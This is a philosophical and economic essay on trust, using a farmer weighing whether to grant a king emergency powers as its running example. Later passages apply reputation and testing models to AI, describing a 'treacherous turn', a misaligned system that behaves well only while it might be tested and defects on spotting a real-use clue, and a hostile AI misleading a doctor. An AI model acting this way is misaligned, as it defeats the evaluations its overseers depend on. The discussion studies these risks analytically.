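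Kant also did not think that atheists were free to behave badly. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he imagines a righteous man, like Spinoza, who is convinced that there is no God and does good without expecting a reward. But this man sees fraud and violence all around him, and the honest people he meets suffer poverty, illness and early death just as animals do, until everyone ends up in the grave. Kant thinks that the man must either give up the highest good as impossible or assume that God exists, but that he has to keep his promises either way.

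The doubtful step is from the first two premises to the others, because promoting something is different from achieving it. A doctor can have a duty to reduce suffering even though no doctor could end it. If Kant's righteous man has a duty only to bring the world somewhat closer to the highest good, only some improvement has to be possible, and he can bring that about without God's help.

Thomas Wizenmann, a contemporary of Kant's, objected to the form of the argument. A man in love may have dreamed up a perfect woman and feel that he needs her to exist, but he can't conclude from this that she does. Kant agreed about the lover, but replied that the lover's need comes from his inclinations, whereas the need for God comes from a law that applies to every rational being.

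This shows that the postulate is more than a private wish, but needing something to be true doesn't make it true. Kant said that if the highest good were impossible, the moral law that commands us to promote it would be false. An atheist who accepts his premises could therefore argue that since there is no God, the highest good is impossible, and so we have no duty to promote it. Kant's argument persuades only people who are surer of this duty than they are that God doesn't exist.

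Kant also thought it fortunate that we can't prove God's existence. If we could see God and eternity as clearly as we see the things around us, he wrote, most of us would obey the moral law out of fear and nobody would obey it from duty. Satan similarly suspected that Job served God only because God rewarded him.

Johann Gottlieb Fichte believed in a moral order without a personal God behind it. In a 1798 essay, he argued that anyone who sets out to do their duty assumes that its aim can be achieved, and so already believes in an order in which every truly good action succeeds and every bad one fails. He held that this living order is itself God and that we need no other. He thought a personal God would have to be limited, as we are. An anonymous pamphleteer accused him of atheism, and he lost his post at the University of Jena in 1799. Fichte thought the real atheist was someone who would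 not listen to his conscience until he had worked out whether the results would suit him.

The moral order that Fichte calls God has no discretion, so believers can rely on it but cannot strictly trust it, and nobody has betrayed them if it fails. The belief can also be dangerous in practice. Fichte said that we must not lie even if the world would fall to pieces as a result. If the farmer has promised to support the king and leaves the consequences to the moral order, he may keep his promise to a tyrant while his neighbours suffer for it.

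### Küng and Ogden on basic trust

The Catholic theologian Hans Küng and the Protestant theologian Schubert Ogden began their arguments for theism from trust instead of duty. Boyd (1986), in *The Defense of Theism in Schubert Ogden and Hans Kung*, compares their arguments and rejects both.

Küng thought everyone has to take some attitude towards a reality that might or might not have order, meaning and value. Fundamental trust is the decision to say yes to it. He took the opposite, nihilism, very seriously and did not think anyone could refute it. But he thought trust proves reasonable as we live by it, whereas nobody can keep up complete mistrust, because even a nihilist sometimes has to set suspicion aside to live.

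On Küng's view, an atheist can trust reality and lead a fully moral life but cannot explain why reality deserves this trust. A person may trust successfully for years and still wonder whether anything supports that trust. Küng thought that only belief in God, as the ground and support of reality, makes trust fully rational. He presented this belief as a further decision, which reality encourages but we may refuse.

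Ogden thought we had no such choice. Anyone who acts assumes that it matters what he does, and a scientist who investigates something assumes that it is coherent enough to investigate. Ogden even counted suicide as evidence of basic confidence, since a person who kills himself treats his life as worth doing something about. He used the word "God" for whatever in our experience of the whole produces and justifies this confidence. It follows that everyone believes in God at some level, including those who sincerely deny it.

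Küng complained that Ogden never considers nihilism as a real alternative, which seems fair. Flew asked what a believer's assurances were guarantees against, and he could have asked Ogden what a person without basic confidence would be like. If someone who despairs and kills himself still has basic confidence, we learn very little about how he sees the world from knowing that he has it. Boyd adds that a confidence compatible with nihilism and suicide can hardly banish fear, which Ogden hoped faith would do.

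The argument has a more general fault, which affects Küng's as well. If the first premise is that trust in reality is fully justified, and such trust is justified only if reality is good, then reality is good. But people who doubt that reality is good will doubt the premise for the same reason. If the premise is only that we can't help trusting, they may accept it, but our trust might still be mistaken. Boyd points out that people hold phobias and paranoid beliefs with great conviction, and that many neuroses begin in childhood, as trust does. Küng and Ogden don't rule out the possibility that trust is a defence against despair.

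A follower of Küng could reply that phobias get people into trouble and trust mostly doesn't. A man who is terrified of lifts can ride in one and discover that nothing happens. That gives him a good reason to prefer trust to terror, but the reason is ordinary evidence about lifts. Boyd similarly suggests that we may believe nature is orderly because science has succeeded, and that we may trust people because we have found them trustworthy. Ogden's "whatever it is" that justifies our confidence could then be many familiar facts about the world, which he gives no good reason to call God.

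Robert Adams asks for less in *Moral Faith* (1995), where he describes moral faith as a stance towards goodness, duty and what human beings can do. He calls faith in a form of words a sort of idolatry. He thinks a moral person needs to believe, among other things, that other people's lives are worth living and that one person's good isn't hopelessly opposed to everyone else's. A nurse looking after a man in despair, for example, may have to believe that his life is worth living when he doesn't believe it himself. Reasonable people can doubt such things, and no experiment will settle them, so it makes sense to speak of faith. Although Adams is a theist, these two beliefs are about human beings, and both could be true in an indifferent universe.

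### Trusting people instead

In her 1980 essay "Secular Faith", Annette Baier proposed that people without a God can put their faith in "the human community and its evolving procedures" (quoted in Prescott 2018, *The Secular Problem of Evil*). Descartes distrusted his teachers and reasoned alone, so he needed God to guarantee his conclusions. Baier suggests that he should have kept the help of other people. No scientist can check everything, but scientists can check one another's work, and over time they correct many of their mistakes and improve their methods for finding them.

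Baier says something similar about justice. Someone who acts justly before knowing whether others will do the same may lose by it. They act in the faith that a community of just people is possible and that their example will help create it. This is still faith, because the others may let them down, but it is faith in people, and it can become better founded as more of them join in. Baier admits in a note that she has left out what she calls the really difficult question of what to do when the person taking the risk also commits others to it. The farmer faces that question, because the king's army will march over his neighbours' fields too.

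The part of Baier's thesis about evolving procedures matters because communities have done terrible things. A parliament that makes a bad law can repeal it, and a court can overturn its own ruling. The king is asking for powers that would place him beyond such procedures. Someone with Baier's faith would therefore have a reason to side with the parliament, however good the king seems.

Baier thought religious trust infantile and dangerous. In *Secular Trust*, Pawar answers her with Kierkegaard's sharp distinction between true and false believers. But Pawar concedes that this gives outsiders no reason to trust Christians, because on Kierkegaard's view a person would need to be a true Christian, or at least know Christianity very well, to tell true believers from false ones. Abraham's neighbours had the same difficulty in judging his faith.

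### Deep atheism

An atheist may give up God but go on trusting something else in the same way, such as nature, history or human reason. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Carlsmith calls this shallow atheism. Deep atheism is a fundamental mistrust that also extends to nature and bare intelligence. His main example of a deep atheist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The claim that intelligence does not bring goodness matters most for machines, but the reasoning behind deep atheism is more general.

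If a perfect God made everything, we can expect whatever exists to be good in some way, even when we can't see how. Without such a God, things may still be good, but we need evidence before we think so. Carlsmith says the natural starting assumption is that things are indifferent, not that they are bad. He compares the world to a shaken box of sand. The sand is probably not good if only sandcastles count as good, but it is probably fine if anything that isn't suffering does. So how pessimistic we should be before looking depends partly on how particular our values are.

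Carlsmith objects to arguments like Kant's and Küng's. People who believe in God or in objective moral truths sometimes say that if they were wrong, life would be meaningless and everything would be permitted. He points out that this treats the horror of a conclusion as evidence that it is false, which should make us trust their thinking on the subject less. Someone who wants the truth has to accept that it may be as bad as the evidence allows.

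A deep atheist can still trust people. Carlsmith says that parents, teachers and institutions can earn trust by how they perform, and that we may find strong evidence in their favour. Constant vigilance is also tiring and takes time and resources. Checking a parent's answer makes sense only if the child expects to improve on it, and sometimes the child would do worse. A deep atheist could therefore decide to trust the king after examining his record, as long as the decision didn't depend on a feeling that things generally turn out all right.

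Theists can accept nearly everything that deep atheists say about nature. Animals have been eating one another alive for hundreds of millions of years, and theists may agree that this is horrible and that nature deserves no reverence. They may add that nature is a small and temporary part of a fundamentally good reality, and that God will put everything right in an eternal life. On this view, deep atheists describe nature correctly but mistake it for the whole of reality. This reply is consistent, but what we see of nature can't support it, so theists need other grounds for believing in the rest. Many theists also believe that some people will suffer in hell forever, in which case even a good God's universe does not end well for everyone.

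### Love, loyalty and forgiveness without trust

In *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith is quite sympathetic to deep atheism's mistrust, but he denies that it settles how we should feel about the world. Trusting something, in his sense, roughly means counting on it to end up good. A father can love his five-year-old son without trusting him with the family finances. A climber can find a mountain beautiful while knowing that climbing it would kill her.

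Carlsmith borrows the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's distinction between father love, which depends on whether the child meets a standard, and mother love, which stays with the child when he falls short. Carlsmith adds that real parents of either sex can have both. A parent with father love and a parent with mother love may agree exactly about the child's faults and trust him with the same amount of money. Carlsmith also quotes G. K. Chesterton, who compared the world to a family fortress that we should be less willing to leave the more miserable it is. Someone loyal in this way has a reason to repair the fortress even if she thinks it may fall.

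Forgiveness doesn't require trust either. In Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, the lawyer Roy Cohn dies unrepentant. The ghost of Ethel Rosenberg, whom he helped send to the electric chair, joins in the Jewish prayer for the dead over his body and ends it by insulting him. She would be foolish to trust Cohn with anything, and forgiving him doesn't commit her to doing so. His death also makes him easier to forgive, and Carlsmith makes the same point about vanquished enemies in general.

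This weakens the first premise of the argument for a moral order. People who say that we must trust reality often mean that we need to feel at home in the world and keep working to improve it. If love or loyalty can meet these needs, we may not need to trust reality at all. The bereaved woman could keep loving her god after she stopped counting on it. But Carlsmith says that most loyalties need limits, especially loyalty to the powerful. A farmer who loves his king but doesn't trust him should still keep the parliament.

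A person can also believe in the moral order and refuse to love whoever is responsible for it. Ivan, in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, grants that at the end of time he may see that God was just to let children suffer. He says he doesn't want to see it, and returns his ticket to heaven. If Ivan's position is coherent, as it seems to be, a moral order is not enough to produce the attitude Küng hoped it would support.

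### A friendly corner of an indifferent universe

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, doubts that "deep atheism" is a good name, because someone could believe firmly in God and think him cruel. Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He thinks the universe looks indifferent on the whole, or even hostile, but has some surprising features that let small physical systems, such as human beings, make parts of it safe. We can understand our surroundings well enough to change them. Immune systems, courts and armies all provide protection, and we can easily imagine a universe too chaotic for any of them to work.

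Nielsen admits that only a fairly friendly part of a universe could contain creatures able to notice its friendliness. He also worries that the friendliness may not last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technology may destroy most civilisations that discover it. If so, the features of the universe that let us build safe places may also let us destroy them.

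Optimistic cosmism gives people more hope than bare indifference would, though it guarantees nothing. It implies that a trustworthy government is possible, since people have built fairly good ones. But people made the courts and armies in Nielsen's friendly corner, and an army protects a farmer only while its commander wants it to.

### Trust in the world after torture

Paul Prescott argues that human beings can't function without trusting the universe, whatever it is like, and concludes that atheists have a problem of evil too. He calls a world good enough if at least some people could meet their basic psychological needs in it while seeing the human condition clearly. Such a world might have a moral order, which guarantees that a good person will be secure in the end, or it might have no moral order but still be regular and mild enough for people to cope. In a disabling world, people can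 keep going only by deceiving themselves.

Prescott's evidence that we need to trust in a good-enough world comes from psychology. Young children assume that they are safe and that their parents love them, whether or not this is true. According to Prescott, psychologists widely agree that adults never outgrow their reliance on this trust. Severe abuse, torture and disaster can destroy it, and people may then temporarily lose their ability to think, remember and act coherently.

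So far this resembles Küng's case for fundamental trust, but Prescott draws the opposite lesson. If psychologically healthy people have to trust the world, they will trust it whether or not it deserves it, so their trust is no evidence about the world. The psychoanalytic philosopher Jonathan Lear had argued that the world must be good enough because healthy adults exist and could not have developed otherwise. Prescott answers that this shows only that those adults had good-enough surroundings. The world as a whole could still be disabling, and they might never find out.

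Prescott thinks theism is indefensible, but says that atheists rely on a kind of faith too. They argue against God by saying that the world is full of terrible suffering that nothing redeems, yet in daily life they trust that the world is good enough to live in. An atheist could reply that she has no view about the world as a whole, and trusts only her own street, her doctor and her friends. Prescott grants that for practical purposes a good-enough local environment is all anyone needs.

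In *At the Mind's Limits* (1966), the writer Jean Améry says that a prisoner loses part of his trust in the world at the first blow from a policeman, and that torture destroys the rest for good. The Gestapo had arrested Améry in Belgium in 1943 for handing out anti-Nazi leaflets. SS men tortured him in the fort of Breendonk, and he was later a prisoner in Auschwitz.

Améry said that trust in the world includes unprovable beliefs about nature, such as that every event has a cause. He thought a more important part was the certainty that other people will respect the boundaries of one's body because written or unwritten social contracts require it. He said trust also includes the expectation of help. An injured child expects its mother to come, and even a wounded soldier can hope for an ambulance, but a man whom the police are beating in a cell knows that no one will help him.

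Most of this is about other people. Améry had lost his confidence that others would leave him unharmed and that someone would help him if they didn't. He doesn't describe a discovery about God or the direction of history, and the laws of nature worked as usual in Breendonk. Prescott cites research that fits his account, in which people recovered better from terrible experiences when others supported them and suffered a "second injury" when others did not. This evidence suggests that trust needs a decent society more than a just universe.

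But Améry also noticed that religious prisoners and committed Marxists in Auschwitz generally coped better than unbelieving intellectuals like himself. Both groups believed in a moral order, in which either God would bring justice or history would defeat their enemies. He admired their strength but did not want to share their beliefs. Nor did he treat that strength as evidence for the beliefs, which could hardly both have been true as their followers understood them. One man's recollections can't establish how much such beliefs help. If he was right, belief in a cosmic order may matter most to people who have lost every social order, though it gave these prisoners no reason to trust the guards.

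### From the universe to the king

Few people consult their beliefs about the universe before they trust someone. The wife who is certain that her husband won't poison her soup may well be an atheist who trusts him because of what she has seen of him in forty years. A moral order seems to add nothing to her reasons. Ogden would say that she believes in one without knowing it, but we have already seen that such a belief amounts to little. Unless he has a better reply, her case refutes the claim that reasonable trust requires belief in a moral order.

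Even if there is a moral order and the farmer knows it, he still doesn't know much about his king. Kant's God will make people as happy as they deserve, but perhaps only in another life, so the king may still burn down the farm in this one. Fichte's order ensures that good actions succeed, but kings may still act badly. Küng holds that reality has meaning and value, but such a reality can still include tyrants.

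The farmer already knows roughly how often kings have turned out badly. If he learns that a just God has been in charge all along, he has no reason to expect a better king this time, because that God permitted the bad ones. Learning that the universe is indifferent wouldn't give him reason to expect a worse king either, since the good kings of the past were still good. To expect a better king, he would need a moral order that specially protected people against bad ones, and the history he knows doesn't suggest such an order. Experiments suggest that people readily assume the world is just, so he should also be suspicious if he finds it easy to believe in such protection.

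A moral order could reduce what the farmer stands to lose, whether he supports the king or refuses him. If God will make up in heaven for whatever a bad king does to him, God would presumably also make up for what the invaders do to him.

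## When trusting is worth the risk

Whatever he believes about heaven, the farmer can compare what he might gain by supporting the king with what he might lose. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory*, treated the decision to trust as a bet of this kind. His rule for when to take the bet needs three numbers:

- p, the probability that the king will use his new powers well;
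- G, how much better off the farmer will then be than if he had refused;
- L, how much worse off he will be than if he had refused, should the king abuse the powers.

Supporting the king is the better bet when the possible gain, weighted by its probability, is larger than the possible loss, weighted by its probability:

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L).

The fraction L/(G + L) is the trust threshold. If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 90/100, so the farmer should be more than 90 per cent sure that the king is good before trusting him. If a bad king could do 990 units of harm, the farmer should be more than 99 per cent sure.

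The same rule applies to trustees and investment managers. The entry on fiduciary duties in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law considers someone who might hand over $100 at a 50 per cent risk of embezzlement. Under Coleman's rule, she should hand it over only if honest service would be worth more than $100 to her, which few investment managers could promise.

So far, refusing has left the farmer where he was. Suppose he would lose an amount C by refusing, because the enemy would take part of his harvest. Compared with refusing, he gains G + C by supporting a good king and loses L − C by supporting a bad one. The threshold becomes (L − C)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 90 and C at 40, it drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If C were more than 90, he should support even a king he knew to be bad, as people sometimes side with their own tyrant against a worse invader.

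A king can exploit this by punishing refusal. If he burns the barns of people who refuse him, C rises and the threshold falls. The burning is also evidence against the king, so p falls too, but the farmer may still do best to support him, which would be giving in rather than trusting him.

The three numbers also affect one another. *Risk and Trust* points out that people often have more reason to let others down when more is at stake. For example, someone who would return a lost purse might keep a lost fortune. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that giving an AI system more power also gives it new kinds of decisions to make. The farmer therefore needs to know how likely the king is to rule well with an army and no parliament, a position the king has never been in.

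### Learning from good conduct

To see how much the farmer could learn from the king's record, suppose every king is either good or an imitator. A good king always behaves well. An imitator has bad aims but behaves well while others are judging him, and will abuse the new powers once he has them. Then p is the probability that the king is good.

Say that the farmer starts at 0.5. Each year the king has a chance to steal from the grain fund, which counts as a test. A good king passes every test, and an imitator passes each one with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the king is good after n passes is

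1/(1 + 0.9ⁿ).

After 20 passes this is about 0.89, just short of the threshold when L is 90. The farmer needs 44 passes to exceed 0.99, and far more if the imitator is more careful and passes each test with probability 0.99.

| Possible loss L (with G = 10) | Threshold | Passes needed if an imitator passes 90% of tests | Passes needed if an imitator passes 99% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 21 | 219 |
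| 990 | 0.99 | 44 | 458 |
| 9,990 | 0.999 | 66 | 688 |

If the imitator never slips, both kinds of king pass every test, so passing is not evidence for either. The farmer's probability that the king is good stays at 0.5, even after a thousand years of tests.

Good kings also make mistakes, which makes their record harder to interpret. Suppose a good king passes each test with probability 0.98 instead of 1. Twenty passes now raise the farmer's confidence that the king is good to only about 0.85, and a single failure after that lowers it to about 0.52. An imitator is five times as likely to fail a test as a good king, so one failure cancels nearly twenty years of good conduct.

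### The sensible knave

Hume described a careful imitator of honest people in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is usually the best policy, but "takes advantage of all the exceptions" by cheating when it would profit him and do no noticeable harm to society. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument that would satisfy such a man. But he thought that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to a great temptation and lose everyone's trust for good.

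Hume's knave is like the imitator who slips one time in ten. He is caught because he is weak, so continued good conduct is some evidence that an agent is not a knave. Economists have since asked what an imitator without this weakness would do.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, imagine a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns *a*, which is more than 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market and earn nothing, or start a price war that costs it 1 and leaves the rival worse off than if it had stayed out. Reinhard Selten had shown that a price war wouldn't deter later rivals if everyone knew the chain's payoffs. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price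 war in the second-last town would deter nobody, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the owner of the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner can now profit by pretending to be that sort of person. In one version, rivals put the chance at one in a thousand, yet they stay out while more than ten towns remain because they know an ordinary owner would fight to protect his reputation. At that stage rivals would learn nothing about him from a price war, since either kind of owner would start one. An ordinary owner becomes likely to reveal that he is ordinary only near the end.

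Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, studied the same problem in more detailed models. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the pretence can survive even if every rival knows the truth, as long as they aren't sure the others know it. Nobles who all privately think their king is a fraud might keep treating him as a saint for the same reason.

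These models are about toughness, but a king can also build a reputation for kindness. Suppose that a bad king could gain D by abusing his present powers today, after which nobody would give him more. The new powers would be worth V to him, and continued good conduct will earn them with probability q. He values a later gain at a fraction w of an immediate one. He will wait if

wqV > D.

If D is 5, q is 0.5 and w is 0.8, he will wait for powers worth 100, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 is 40, which is more than D. He won't wait for powers worth 10, since that gives only 4. Similarly, in Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary owner stops pretending at the first challenge if he values the next town's profit at less than 1/(a + 1) of the same profit now. That fraction is a third when a is 2 and a tenth when a is 9, so even quite impatient owners keep pretending when the prize is larger.

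Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of goodness when it brings a larger reward. Suppose that half of all bad kings would cheat on a test if passing it brought only a small reward, but only one in twenty would cheat if passing it could lead to absolute power. If the king passes once, the farmer's confidence that he is good rises from 0.5 to 0.67 in the first case, but only to 0.51 in the second. Absolute power also lets a bad king do more harm, so the farmer needs more confidence in the second case, even though the king's record is weaker evidence there.

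Once the king has permanent powers, a bad king who behaved well for years to get them can stop, which writers on AI call a treacherous turn. If parliament could take the powers back, he might have to behave well for the rest of his life. The farmer could then rely on assurance, or on the kind of continuing interest on which Hardin based trust.

As Hume thought, real knaves are often vainer and less patient than one who behaves well for years while waiting for a chance to betray, so a long clean record is usually some evidence of goodness. It is weaker evidence about a king who has kept his throne for ten years, because he is probably better at waiting than most people.

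### Signals and hidden tests

A king could show that he is good by doing something that a bad king would have to sacrifice too much to imitate. Suppose he agrees that the new powers will end with the war, and gives parliament the keys to the armoury so that it can hold him to this. A king who only wants to defend the border loses little, while one who wants to plunder the country for thirty years loses most of what he was hoping for. Fasting for a month would not distinguish the two, because both would be equally hungry.

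An imitator will sacrifice a great deal for a kingdom. In the example above, he would accept any loss up to 40 for an even chance of powers worth 100 to him. Gifts to the poor and a modest palace are small sacrifices by comparison. A signal that demands enough to deter him will usually take away some of the power itself, as constitutional commitments do, so it provides assurance as well as information about character.

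One can also test an agent without letting it know that it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers an AI system that may have bad aims, whose owner can run it through a task many times before deciding whether to use it for real. If the system knows which runs are tests, it will behave well in them whatever its aims, so the tests can't reveal what those aims are. The paper therefore assumes that the owner can erase the system's memory after each run and make the tests look exactly like the real task.

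The bad system now has a problem. If it always behaves well, it will pass, but it will also behave well when it matters, which it doesn't want. If it always behaves badly, the owner will never use it. Since it can't tell the runs apart, the best it can do is to behave well with some fixed probability each time. Suppose that in real use it would gain R from the bad action and lose 1 from the good one, and that the owner will use it only after N clean tests. Its best probability of behaving well is then

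N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 9 and N is 20, a bad system has about a 0.86 chance of passing each test, and it will pass all 20 less than 5 per cent of the time. An owner who started out 50 per cent sure that the system was good can be about 96 per cent sure after it passes them all. Even a bad system that gets through will do the right thing 86 per cent of the time, because it can't tell whether the tests have ended. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining.

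All this depends on the system not knowing whether it is being tested. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that the system must also forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. Chen and colleagues find that many tests can still expose a bad system that gets unreliable clues about where it is, if the owner commits to a testing policy in advance. An unmistakable clue is a bigger problem. In one case in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), the system sometimes sees something that could appear only in real use. If this happens often enough, the system can behave perfectly until it sees the clue, and extra tests won't catch it. If such clues are very rare, waiting for one is no longer worthwhile for the system, and more tests may help.

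The method hardly works with a king. Parliament might send a stranger to offer him a bribe, and he might not guess that it was a trick, but nobody can stage a convincing false grant of absolute power and then make him forget it.

### Evidence of motives

The farmer could also look for evidence of what the king wants, apart from how the king behaves when others are judging him. Suppose he finds letters that the king wrote as a younger son, before anyone expected him to rule. If a good man would be ten times as likely as a bad one to write them, they raise the farmer's confidence that the king is good from 0.5 to about 0.91. Watching the king pass for 20 years would raise it less, if a bad king imitating a good one slips one time in ten.

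The letters are useful only because the prince had no reason to pretend. If he had thought someone might read them one day, an imitator in his place would have written much the same letters. *Risk and Trust* describes a woman organising a protest group under a repressive government. The people she could trust may have good reason to conceal the qualities she is looking for, while government agents may pretend to have them. She might choose relatives and friends of existing members, because they have more to lose if they betray the group. That is sensible, but she learns as much about their incentives as about their motives.

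Even perfect evidence of the king's present motives would not show what he will want after twenty years of absolute power, and he may not know himself.

### Small steps

If the farmer can't find out enough in advance, he can try trusting the king a little. Suppose he is 85 per cent sure that the king is good, but should be 90 per cent sure before supporting a full grant. Parliament proposes a trial in which the king commands a hundredth of the army for one season. At worst, the farmer loses 0.9 instead of 90. If half of all imitators would abuse this small command, a trial without abuse would raise his confidence to about 92 per cent, and he could then support the full grant.

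Raub (2017) repeats Karl Popper's argument that people should change institutions one thing at a time, because they can then more easily trace a bad result to its cause. Lloyd Carr, in *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*, would call the trial an experiment and not yet trust, but that is no objection to the trial if the farmer is still deciding whether to trust the king.

A small trial is safe because there is little to steal, but that also gives an imitator little reason to steal. If no imitator would risk the throne for one season with a hundredth of the army, the farmer's confidence is still 0.85 when the season ends. In Kreps and Wilson's model, dividing the same total stakes into more and smaller rounds makes the pretence last longer, and in the limit it lasts until the end. To learn much, the farmer would have to offer a real temptation, which would put more at risk.

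Small steps can still limit the damage. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a doctor deciding which facts about patients to give an AI system that may be trying to help or to harm. If the doctor gives the system only a fact that singles out 1 per cent of the patients, a hostile system can cause at most that 1 per cent to be treated wrongly, and a helpful one will do correspondingly less good. Cutting G and L by the same proportion doesn't change the threshold, so the farmer who is 85 per cent sure has no reason to take the small bet unless he will learn something from it.

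Small grants of power may also give away more than they seem. Fudenberg and Liang show that if half of the patients need the treatment, a hostile system could use that fact to get the other 99 per cent treated. Similarly, a king who commands only the bridges can keep parliament from meeting. The grants have to be reversible as well as small, but at some point the king will have enough soldiers to refuse to give the power back.

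### Ruin and unknown odds

Critics of expected value often say that it handles irreversible losses badly. Suppose a gambler is offered a bet that doubles his stake nine times out of ten and otherwise loses it. If he stakes everything he has each time for 20 rounds, his average result is more than 100,000 times his original fortune, but he has only about a 12 per cent chance of ending with anything. If he wants his fortune to grow as fast as possible in the long run, he should stake only 80 per cent of it each time.

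The farmer can't stake only 80 per cent of a permanent grant. He may also be making the bet many times, because the powers will pass to the king's heirs. If the king and each heir have a 90 per cent chance of being good, the chance that the king and his first six heirs are all good is less than half.

Defenders of expected value can correctly reply that the farmer should include the heirs when he works out L, which may push the threshold well above 0.9. If he treats the permanent loss of freedom as infinitely bad, as some people would, no finite gain could justify any risk of it. But if the invaders might also enslave the country for good, refusing would be infinitely bad too. The farmer is better off using a very large finite number, although he will find it hard to say whether it should be 990 or 9,990.

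The starting value of p is just as hard to choose. *Risk and Trust* distinguishes the chance of losing a hand in a fair poker game, which a player can calculate, from the chance that the game is rigged, which is much harder to estimate. The farmer's doubt about the king is of the second kind. Nothing in the example justified starting at 0.5. If he had started at 0.1, he would have needed 42 passes instead of 21 to get above 0.9.

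The farmer might do better to admit that he has only a range for p. *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception* uses a rule from Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that gives some weight to each end of the range. Suppose the farmer thinks p is between 0.7 and 0.97. With G at 10 and L at 90, supporting the king is worth −20 at the lower end and 7 at the upper end. Under this rule, he should support him only if he gives the lower end less than about 26 per cent of the weight.

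Fudenberg and Liang assign no probability to the AI system being good and compare only the best and worst cases. In their opening example, 40 per cent of patients would benefit from a treatment. Each correct treatment counts as a gain of 1 and each mistaken one as a loss of 1. At best, the system identifies exactly the right patients, for an average gain of 0.4 per patient. At worst, it falsely reports that two-thirds of the other 60 per cent need the treatment. The doctor knows the overall figure of 40 per cent, but the lie is consistent with it, so she treats that entire 60 per cent, for an average loss of 0.6 per patient. If she would otherwise treat nobody, she should use the system only if she gives the best case more than 60 per cent of the weight. This is Coleman's threshold again, 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6), but the 60 per cent now measures how hopeful she has to be, and she has no evidence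 for deciding how hopeful to be.

### Trust as more than a bet

Another objection is that people who trust one another don't calculate. Raub answers a similar objection to rational choice theory in general. The theory requires people's choices to be consistent in certain ways. People whose choices meet this requirement act as if they were maximising something, but they need not calculate anything. A farmer who has never heard of probability can still be more careful with kings than with neighbours, as Coleman's rule recommends.

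This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because trusting people and calculating the risks seem to involve different reasons. *Risk and Trust* gives the example of hiring a company to dredge a harbour. The client could study the risks of contamination herself, or she could ask whether the company is honest and competent and leave the rest to it. If she supervises every stage, she is hardly trusting the company, like the farmer who inspects every levee.

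Coleman's rule is about what to do, not whom to trust, so the farmer may have to support a king he distrusts or refuse one he trusts. Suppose he likes his king, believes the king owes it to him to govern well, and would feel betrayed if the king didn't. If he is 95 per cent sure that the king will govern well and the threshold is 99 per cent, he should still refuse.

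## Experiments on trust, power and betrayal

Economists and psychologists have studied how people decide whether to trust someone, often with the trust game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe described in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). In its basic version, 32 people each received $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous partner in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back.

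*The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust* explains that if all the players care only about money and know this about one another, the partners will return nothing, so nobody will send anything. But 30 of the 32 sent something. The average player sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, so trusting lost a little money. In 2011 Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin pooled 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 players in 35 countries. On average, players sent half their money and their partners returned 37 per cent of the tripled amount, or about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

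Trusting a stranger therefore roughly breaks even, and many people are fairly honest even when they would face no consequences for dishonesty. But the amount someone sends doesn't measure only trust, since some senders may just be generous or enjoy gambling.

### Betrayal and bad luck

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) compared trusting a person with taking a gamble, in an experiment with 145 people from the Boston area. A player could take $10 for certain or leave the outcome to a partner, who would choose either $15 for each of them or $22 for himself and $8 for the player. Players stated the lowest chance of a fair partner at which they would take the risk. A second group faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided between them. A third group also faced the urn, but had no partner whose payoff depended on the draw.

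Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the risk if the probability of a good outcome were above 2/7, or about 0.29, which is Coleman's trust threshold for these payoffs. When a draw from the urn determined the outcome, the minimum probability players would accept averaged 0.32 if they had a partner and 0.37 if they did not. When the partner determined it, the average was 0.54. Only 29 per cent of the partners chose the fair split.

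If players valued money in proportion to its amount, those who asked for 0.54 treated $8 from a cheat as worth about $4, while those who asked for 0.32 treated $8 from an unlucky draw as worth about $7.60. So being cheated seems to have bothered people about as much as losing another $3.50.

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with 688 students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. In the combined data from these students and the Americans, people again wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries and largest in Oman. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the difference was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

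Some of this gap may come from the method. In theory, the odds players demand should not depend on the odds they expect, but *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* finds that people demand less when their prospects are worse. If players expected better odds from a stranger than from an urn, they would have demanded more of the stranger for that reason alone. Other experimenters have even found people more willing to trust a stranger than to take a similar gamble.

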